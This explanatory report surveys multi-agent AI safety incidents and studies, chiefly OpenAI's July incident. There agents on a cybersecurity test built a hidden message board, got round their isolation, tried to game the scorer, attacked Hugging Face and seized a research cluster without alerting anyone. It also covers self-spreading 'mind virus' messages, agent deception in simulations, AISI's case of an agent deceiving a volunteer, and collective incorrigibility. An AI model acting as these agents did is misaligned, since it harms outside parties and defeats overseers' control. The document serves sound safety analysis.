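Emergence World is a simulated town where ten agents earn energy to stay alive, vote on laws, and can steal, punch or commit arson even though the rules forbid it. Its maker, Emergence AI, sells agent software, and Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, calls it an enterprise AI start-up. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports these results from one 15-day run of each version:

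| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| All four models mixed | 352 | 3 |

The detailed figures in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) give little support to the company's most striking claim, that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, learned intimidation and theft from other models. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions (0.04%), all by the same agent. Grok agents changed far more, with their crime rate falling from 4.6% among copies to 0.4% in the mixed town. Two Gemini agents committed 91% of the crimes in this breakdown, which adds up to 237 crimes, not 352.

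Agents in the Claude-only town also made false claims that its crime count does not include. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against their account balances and found 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. In the mixed town, they confirmed 12 deceptions, none by Claude agents. If anything, that is the opposite of contamination, though it rests on two agents in one run. Emergence AI says it makes no causal claims about the models. It also argues that agents need formally verified safety systems, a conclusion that could help its business.

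### Ideas that mostly failed to spread

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tried to create messages that agents would adopt and pass on, and concluded that the danger is real but limited. Some messages promoted a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI, and others asked agents to do something, such as run an unknown installation script. The researchers, some of them from Anthropic, had a language model rewrite the messages over many generations and kept the versions that spread best.

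In the main test, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history afterwards, so a message survived only if the agent saved it in a file. When a message asked for an action, agents that saved it in the instruction file they loaded at every waking infected 55% of the agents they met. Agents that saved it elsewhere infected only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. By the R formula, each agent must have about two meetings for the message to keep spreading in the first case, and about six in the second.

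These rates come from messages bred to succeed against two fairly small models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Having a task also protected agents, because they worked on it and didn't pass the message on. A short paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas stopped infection completely, even when the researchers bred new messages against it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to clean up their files.

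Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local imitation of Moltbook, where their messages spread only when a script directly overwrote the agent's instructions. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at such messages but no evidence that any had spread widely. Messages can also influence agents without a visible argument, and a warning is less likely to work against these. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that a bias planted through seemingly unrelated text weakened but persisted as it passed through a network of six agents.

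### Influence or prior susceptibility

A warning stopped the engineered messages completely, but 82% of Vaid's agents still cheated after a warning once the record had accepted a cheat. The agents' existing incentives probably explain the difference. An agent hired to write code gains nothing by promoting whales, whereas cheating helped Vaid's agents pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

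Experiment 16 makes it possible to roughly separate the influence of an example from an agent's existing tendency to cheat. Of every 96 gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated after seeing one accepted cheat, about 44 would have cheated without seeing it. For gpt-4.1, it was about 9 of every 86. The example strongly influenced both models, but luna was also much more likely to cheat without it.

Outside an experiment, agents that see a bad example may have been looking for one. Anderson raises this doubt in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* about the OpenAI agents that cited their peers' behaviour in July 2026, because they probably would not have found the others' messages unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. An owner can test for this by hiding the shared record from a randomly chosen group of agents. If 30% of the agents that can see the record cheat, and 25% of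 those that can't see it also cheat, blocking messages will prevent little of the cheating, and the owner should look first at the task and the model.

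## Agents that cooperate without being asked: the incidents of July 2026

In most of Vaid's experiments, the researcher planted the first cheat and decided which agents could see it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI built a shared record themselves. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. One agent started a message board, about 1,200 agents found it, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to work together or to attack anyone.

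Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's investigation, and a longer technical report gives the details. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. AI agents read most of this material for them, so individual anecdotes may contain errors.

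Each agent in the test worked on one task, with no heartbeat, until it submitted an answer or ran out of budget. Some ran for days.

### From a note in May to an alert in July

An agent made the first known request for help on 12 May, during a training run. It needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note asking for it in a shared store of software packages. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. They could all use the store because OpenAI had given them the same login for installing software. Over the following weeks, agents got round their isolation and reached the internet.

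| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left requests for a missing file and found each other's notes | Did not notice |
| Late May | Shared ways to reach the internet | A team saw board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Searched the research network | Responders traced this to the test and the board, but let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package store until it failed | Engineers rebuilt the store, which wiped the board |
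| 7–8 July | Built a new board | Restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the test |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The clearest missed opportunity was on 27 June, when responders already had the right explanation but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. In early July, OpenAI closed the known security holes and removed the shared login, but it admits that the leaders of the response didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. Anderson writes that the company cleared the board without detecting it, which is true of those leaders, although other staff had seen it twice.

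The first agents of the new test started on the evening of 7 July, and within 20 hours some were exchanging messages again. Rebuilding the store had deleted the old notes but left the model unchanged. The research model behind most of the activity was trained while the first board existed, so it may have learned to look for such channels. The new agents also used a different method to post messages, which suggests they weren't following leftover instructions.

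Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own network led to the agents, and on 20 July OpenAI connected the two cases. That was 69 days after the first note and 23 days after responders had identified the board.

The attack had mostly ended before OpenAI noticed it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

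### Tasks that agents could not finish

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a flaw in a program, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions stated that getting the flag any other way would not count.

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be broken into through the named flaw. Since models had at some point given correct answers to all but 198, either that estimate is too high or some earlier answers came from forbidden routes.

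An agent with an impossible task and a small budget soon has to stop. OpenAI gave its agents a range of budgets, some far larger than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board. This may be partly because an agent that runs for three days has more chances to come across a message. But OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up and often turned to more forbidden methods as time went on.

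The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had discovered that it could leave entries in the package store and that other agents were using the same store. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 wrongly assumed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

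When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that such channels often began with an agent saving a note in an outside system as memory for its own use. Another agent would then find the note and realise that other agents were present. Any place where agents can save notes and read each other's can therefore become a message board, even if its owner built it for something else. A note on a board reaches every agent that looks there, including agents that start days later, whereas each agent's code in Vaid's networks reached six neighbours.

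OpenAI also trains its models to hand parts of a task to helper agents through an official tool, and believes that the habit carried over to settings without the tool. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

### A coordinator and a division of labour

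About ten hours after the founder's first message, a second agent with the same task arrived, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big]. It had a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. PHASEONE[big] set out to organise the other agents. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". Over the next days it sent hundreds of assignments, most of them to find a general way to get impossible tasks scored as passes.

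Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. But PHASEONE[big] sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, so the board didn't depend on one leader. Most messages weren't orders. About 37,000 contained information or ideas, about 19,000 contained questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 dealt with coordination.

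The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. The founder had come across a restricted dataset there and asked whether anyone had access. On 10 July, another agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent got into part of Hugging Face's systems. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved at that point, but over 90% of the 533 agents active during the attack soon joined. New coordinators took charge, and agents specialised in separate "lanes".

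Few agents joined because another agent had told them to. An AI classifier labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. By its count, 97 hoped to learn how the test's scorer worked and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or the division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, the agents acted together mainly because they had the same problem and expected the same break-in to help.

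### Agents that risked their own task

Several projects on the board needed experiments that could end an agent's run or ruin its task. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. Many agents also believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing their flag through a forbidden route, and recruiters used this as an argument. One agent tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but it seems to have given in after recruiters told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others.

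A calculation with invented numbers shows why such requests could succeed. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its task, and an experiment that would end its run has a 5% chance of producing a useful discovery. The discovery would raise the chances of 200 other agents by 10 percentage points each. By running the experiment, the agent loses an average of 0.02 passes, and the others together gain an average of 0.05 × 200 × 0.10, or one pass. An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse, but one that values the others' passes as much as its own should accept, because the others gain 50 times what it loses.

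Many of these agents accepted. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues found little sign of agents taking from the board without giving anything back. But the agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

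On 9 July, an agent volunteered to try an action that might crash its machine and promised to report back, but it never did. Within about ten minutes, the other agents declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

### Holds, vetoes and quarrels

The agents ran into many of the same collisions as coding agents in a shared repository, and invented rules to prevent them. Shared items had owners, and agents used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file vanished while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up how an agent had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent.

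At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Another found that someone had changed its work despite its HOLD, and considered whether that was reckless or hostile. In a message that OpenAI published, an agent complained that another was blocking a shared queue with constant updates and had ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, one agent posted under another's name by mistake and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, but at least one of them acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

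A signature can prove who wrote an order, but not that the writer had the authority to give it. One agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no more authority than it did.

Some agents refused to take part and left the board. In another case, an agent asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner and request access. The agent that had found the logins and first got into Hugging Face vetoed the email because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

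No agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' transcripts searched for any that considered doing so, and found between three and six. Some of these thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report but didn't look for one. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of no alerts would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was far smaller than 1%, or the agents were too alike for their choices to be independent. About 95% of them ran on the same research model.

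### A great deal of work for no score

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a forbidden way to obtain the flags. Many could have submitted them straight away but held back because, according to ExploitGym's published description, a flag alone isn't enough and the scorer also checks how the agent got it. Agents repeated this on the board, and much of the later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past that check.

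OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to OpenAI, some agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, which did not improve their scores. The mistake didn't start on the board, since several agents had read the description themselves, but new agents picked it up there. An agent that had cheated alone and submitted its flag would have passed.

### Do swarms outperform separate agents?

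Wijk and colleagues believe that, despite this mistake, the group reached technical milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This is untested, because nobody ran the same agents without a board for comparison.

Anthropic made a more controlled comparison while searching for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. It gave 45 agents identical instructions, separate machines and a shared forum, and asked them to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code. The results below are for Claude Mythos Preview.

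| | Swarm | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Counting only flaws in the core code, the swarm found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. The swarm looks three times as efficient when all flaws are counted, but about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had no instructions to look. The swarm's main advantage may have been its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, and a single agent could have that freedom too.

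Anthropic also calls the two methods largely complementary, because they had only 12 flaws in common. But those 12 are more than half of what the separate agents found, and the separate agents would have added only nine flaws to the swarm's total. The model made a much bigger difference, since a swarm running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

An attack on a company may benefit more from cooperation than this search did. Anderson argues that many agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond, and that agents can use one another's discoveries to decide what to look for. The Hugging Face attack fits the second point, since one agent's logins and first way in gave hundreds of others a starting point that few of them would have found alone.

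### Notes between agents in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a related incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code in an open-source project, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert and has found no resulting harm.

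Only a small part of the incident involved several agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with others on the same exercise. It also explained how to reuse accounts and material it had left there, and agents in other runs found and used them. As at OpenAI, the cooperation began when one agent left something where others could read it.

Anderson describes this incident as agents coordinating while they pressured the volunteer. AISI attributes most of the activity to one agent working over a long period, so the worst behaviour doesn't seem to have needed a group. AISI also allowed its agents to use the internet, whereas OpenAI's had to find a way to get access. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in Scientific American against lumping such incidents together, and says the common factor was a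 lack of monitoring.

### Safe members and unsafe groups

Anderson concludes more generally that safety often doesn't carry over from individual members to the group. A group can lack a safety property that every member has, or have a dangerous ability that no member has.

The most precise result of this kind concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Researchers usually model this with the off-switch game, in which an agent is unsure what its owner wants and can act at once, do nothing, or let the owner decide. If the owner knows best, letting the owner decide is usually the agent's best choice. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the game to several agents and shows that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group once they have to take each other's actions into account.

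An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. An agent can buy a used machine that has an 80% chance of suiting its owner. The owner gains $1,000 if the machine is suitable and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so buying at once is worth 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000, or $600 on average. If the agent asks first, the owner approves only a good purchase, so asking is worth 0.8 × $1,000, or $800 on average, and an agent trying to get the best result for its owner will ask.

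Now suppose a second agent is trying to buy the same machine for its own owner, and the machine suits either both owners or neither. If both agents ask their owners first, or both buy immediately, each has an even chance of getting the machine. If only one buys immediately, it gets the machine before the other agent's owner has replied. The table shows the average value to the first agent's owner.

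| | Other agent asks | Other agent buys at once |
|---|---|---|
| First agent asks | $400 | $0 |
| First agent buys at once | $600 | $300 |

Buying at once is better whatever the other agent does, so both agents stop asking first. Each owner ends up with $300 on average instead of $400, even though neither agent has become less loyal or less accurate. This result assumes that the agents asked only because asking made their owners more money. If their permissions forced them to ask before any purchase, they would still ask when competing.

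The OpenAI incident is weaker support for Anderson's lesson, because most of the agents were probably looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. They also weren't racing each other, so the mechanism in the example doesn't apply. But the group did make things worse by giving agents access that few would have gained alone and giving hesitant ones a reason to continue. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

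Anderson also expects groups that form in this way to have more ambitious goals than their members had. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, and groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to stop them. Anderson calls the evidence from OpenAI mixed. The board came back after the wipe, but its agents' goals never went much beyond passing a test.

### How much the special conditions explain

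The OpenAI incident differed from ordinary use in three ways. The main model was a research prototype, the company had reduced its safeguards, and many of the tasks were impossible.

The prototype accounts for most of what happened. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, and never planned to release it. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold publicly, but without its usual cybersecurity filters. One of these Sol agents ran its own code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing a break-in method that other agents had used. On 19 July, agents running on a third model, with different final training, found material that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used it to regain control of the store, so agents less inclined to start such an attack could still continue it.

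In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standard software and instructions of its products. In a large group, though, one agent is enough to start a board. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20,000 agents has an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of doing so. A board is then almost certain. If safeguards like these cut each agent's chance a hundredfold, the chance of a board falls to about 10% in one test, but it is still about 63% over ten tests.

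Impossible tasks are the most common of the three conditions. In the British test, faulty instructions made some runs look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. At OpenAI, the trouble began before ExploitGym was involved. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't open the links it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to break into the package store to reach them. Four days later, the agent that left the first note was missing only a file.

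## Tracing an effect to an agent and deciding who is responsible

OpenAI could work out which agents had attacked Hugging Face because it owned all of them and had kept their transcripts. On the open web, agents belong to many owners and nobody holds all the records. To trace a harm there, an investigator has to find out whether a person or an agent caused it and, if it was an agent, which one and through which actions. A court or an insurer then has to decide who pays.

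### Telling an agent's posts from a person's

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, invented a secret language and declared humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tested whether they had done this on their own by using the heartbeat, the agents' schedule of visits to the site. Moltbook's instructions asked agents to leave at least four hours between visits, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person can prompt an agent at any time, so irregular intervals suggest human involvement.

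Li measured how regularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. If the gaps are 3.8, 4, 4 and 4.2 hours, the coefficient is about 0.04. If they are 0.5, 1, 2 and 12.5 hours, the average is still four hours, but the coefficient is about 1.2. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as human-influenced.

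The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over 14 days. The method needs at least five posts from an agent to classify it. Only 9,838 agents had that many, so the other 82% could not be classified. Of those it could classify, the method labeled 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as in between.

Li then looked for the first post in each of six episodes that made headlines. Claims of consciousness, the religion and cryptocurrency promotion all started with irregular posters. The anti-human manifestos started with an agent in the middle group, but they fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. Talk of "my human" echoed suggestions in Moltbook's instructions, and the origin of the secret language was unclear. No episode began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the viral stories were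 "overwhelmingly human-driven".

### What posting times can't prove

The method can fail to recognize an autonomous agent, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts at random half the time, its coefficient is about 0.71, which puts it in the middle group. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that publishes three posts in quick succession each time it wakes has a coefficient of about 1.4 and counts as human-influenced, even if its owner had no part in the posts. The method also classifies an account as autonomous if a person writes its posts and schedules them every four hours.

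Other work on Moltbook suggests that irregular automation is common. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active near the end of its data. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet their typical gap between actions was under four minutes. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. This shows that irregular timing is poor evidence that a person is controlling an agent, but it can't be used to correct Li's percentages, because these agents are an extreme group and the analysis also covered comments, which Li left out.

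Posting speed is better evidence that software wrote a comment. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites an agent named Dominus that posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Nobody types that fast, but a person could still have told Dominus to answer twenty threads.

On Moltbook, activity could sometimes be traced to both an agent and a person. Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, and had posted nearly all of theirs on a single day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Software must have posted these comments, but a person very probably set it up to flood the site.

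Li mainly checks the method against the shutdown, but describes the shutdown inconsistently. Li writes in one place that human-influenced agents came back first and made up 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours, and in another that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their human operators did. Li also gives the outage as 44 hours, though the stated start and end are almost 68 hours apart. In a version dated five days earlier, Li had found that irregular posters wrote more promotional content and more often belonged to throwaway Twitter accounts. Both associations disappeared in the later version, which used more data and a cruder measure of content.

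Li may still be right about the viral episodes, but the evidence better supports the narrower claim that nobody has shown any of the six to be the work of an agent acting alone.

### Names, identifiers and logs

An investigator who knows that an agent did something may still not know whose agent it was. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under the project's policy on AI contributions. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

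The agent's name was on everything it did, but the name didn't identify a person. The owner later came forward anonymously and told Shambaugh that they had neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand, which outsiders can't check. The owner had also switched the agent between models from several companies, so no provider had a complete record of its work.

Agent identifiers are meant to help trace an agent's actions to its owner. Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed them in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), together with activity logs and real-time monitoring. One possible scheme resembles car number plates. An owner registers an agent with a trusted registry, which checks the owner's identity and issues a secret cryptographic key. The agent's software signs every request with that key, and a website verifies the signature before accepting the request. The public sees only the agent's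 number, but someone harmed by the agent can take that number to the registry, which reveals the owner under agreed conditions, such as a court order.

Moltbook had no such scheme. Li cites researchers at the security company Wiz, who found that roughly 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 each on average. The database was open to anyone and contained the keys agents used to log in. Anyone who copied a key could post as that agent, so the account name on a post from that period is weak evidence of who wrote it.

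Display names can mislead both agents and investigators. In the eighth case of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel they already shared, the agent noticed that the account was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and followed instructions to delete its memory files. Shapira and colleagues therefore distinguish displayed identity from verified authority. A log that recorded only display names would have shown the owner giving the instructions to delete the files.

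Identifiers have limits even when the cryptography works. A thief can steal a key, and an agent can pass its key to helper agents. An owner can replace the model behind an identifier, or the agent can rewrite its own instructions, so the same identifier may stand for quite different behaviour from one month to the next. A signature also doesn't prove authority, as the July incident showed. The hardest problem is that an agent with an ordinary browser can leave the identifier out and pass as a person. A website could prevent this only by making people identify themselves too, which would take away their privacy.

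An identifier links an action to an agent, but explaining the action requires a log. A useful log records what the agent read, which model and instructions it was running on, what it did, what response it got, and whether a person approved the action. Different parties usually hold these records. The owner has the instruction files, the provider has the model's inputs and outputs, and the website has the requests it received. If an agent can edit its own instruction file and nobody keeps the old versions, even the owner may be unable to show who wrote a particular line.

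### How six days of tracing worked

The July investigation illustrates how much work attribution can take when the records are unusually good. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Agents could post only short pieces of text, so most entries were fragments of longer files. The investigators reassembled the entries into around 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

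Many of the 1,300 or so transcripts were millions of tokens long. OpenAI had picked the first 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that would make attacks look more common than they were. At a later visit it added nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the board, but some of these transcripts were already in the first set.

To check whether their collection of transcripts was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 of the board's messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the order of events.

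The six days of work used about $400,000 of computing credits, or around $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided. AI agents did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked it, but some errors went unnoticed for some time. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that Sol lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the cases found were obvious, small-scale tests.

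The investigators also couldn't run the main model again. They could see that an agent had read a message and then joined the attack, but they couldn't remove the message and see what the agent did instead, which is the test needed to answer many questions about causes.

People without access to transcripts have much less to work with. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs an episode of unplanned coordination between agents on a wiki entirely from public traces. Its first version argued that a "two-speed clock" had led the agents to trade information. The second version withdrew that causal claim, and the third describes the clock as an opportunity rather than a cause. A match that the first version treated as evidence turned out to have a 21% probability of arising by chance. The paper deserves credit for listing these corrections, but they show how easily public traces can lead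 to a plausible but unsupported explanation.

### A server that four agents overload

Even a perfect record doesn't always show which agent caused an effect. Suppose a server fails when it receives more than 100 requests a second, and each agent sends 40. The server can handle the 80 requests from two agents, but a third agent brings the total to 120 and the server fails. If any one of the three had sent nothing, the server would have kept running, so each agent was necessary for the failure.

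With four agents, the total is 160. If any one of them stopped, the other three would still send 120, enough to bring the server down. By the same test, none of the four caused the failure, and each owner can truthfully tell the server's operator that their agent made no difference.

Courts faced this problem long before computers, in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. American courts have generally refused to let both fire-starters escape liability on the ground that the other fire would have been enough. A court that holds someone liable must still decide how much they should pay.

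The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to divide responsibility. If the agents arrive one at a time in random order, each agent's share is the probability that its arrival breaks the server. The third arrival always breaks it, and each of the four agents is equally likely to come third, so each bears a quarter of the responsibility. With only three agents, each would bear a third.

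The result is less obvious when the agents send requests at different rates. Suppose one agent sends 80 requests a second and two others send 40 each. In four of the six possible orders of arrival, the server breaks when the big agent arrives. The big agent therefore bears two thirds of the responsibility and each small agent one sixth, although the big agent sent only half of the requests. The owners of the small agents will prefer this split, and the owner of the big agent will prefer one based on the number of requests, so it would be sensible to agree on a rule before anything breaks.

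To calculate Shapley shares, an investigator has to know what would have happened with every possible combination of agents. Four agents have 16 combinations, and 20 agents have over a million. For a server with a known limit, the investigator can calculate these outcomes with arithmetic. For agents that read and react to one another's messages, the investigator would have to rerun the incident many times with different participants.

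The shares also don't measure fault. A clear rule set in advance can make a difficult question about causes much less important. If the operator had published a limit of 25 requests per agent, for example, all four agents would have broken it, and the operator could complain about each of them without showing which one was necessary.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Engineers face a smaller version of the problem when a team of agents with one owner fails at a task and they want to know what to fix. Researchers have built tests for methods that automate this search. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and it is the one at fault, although later agents carried the mistake into the final answer.

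In the tests, the decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition gives strange results for the overloaded server. With three agents, the first to arrive is responsible, although the other two did exactly the same thing. With four, nobody is responsible, because correcting any one agent's error would not have prevented the overload. The definition works much better when each agent hands its result to the next than when many act at the same time.

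The best-known test is Who&When. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, for which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in failure logs from 127 systems. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 1,140 much longer runs, in which the decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports the newest scores on both tests. Researchers planted the errors in Who&When Pro, which Guo and colleagues used, so the location of each error is certain.

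| Test and date of result | Type of run | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, May 2025 | Mostly short | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, November 2026 | Mostly short | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA Bench, August 2026 | Long | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench, November 2026 | Long | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro, October 2026 | Planted errors, one type of system | 84.0% | 80.9% |

Results on the original test have improved, but they somewhat overstate how well models would do in practice. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, which the owner of a failed agent often doesn't have. Organising the log better helped more than using a better model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 28.3% of cases when simply asked to read the whole log, and in 46.2% with the new method. GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, reached 46.7% with the same method.

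Scores on long runs have barely changed since August. The best result is 36%, even when an answer within five steps of the marked one counts as correct. Standing agents, which may run for weeks, will produce even longer logs.

The 80.9% accuracy on planted errors is a poor guide to ordinary failures. On natural failures from a system of the same design, Guo and colleagues found the right step only 31.0% of the time. Many of the runs with planted errors were very short, and accuracy fell to 56.1% on those with more than seven agent steps. Guo and colleagues also found that a log field revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs. They removed the field before testing, but other studies may not have.

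An engineer can use a list of likely culprits even if it is wrong a third of the time, because checking each one takes little effort, but the same error rate is alarming for someone deciding who should pay for a loss. The tests are also easy in two ways that matter when agents have different owners, since the logs are complete and every agent works on the same task. Luo and colleagues also point out that nobody has yet corrected the steps their method picks out and rerun the tasks to see whether the tasks then succeed.

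### Owner, provider or platform

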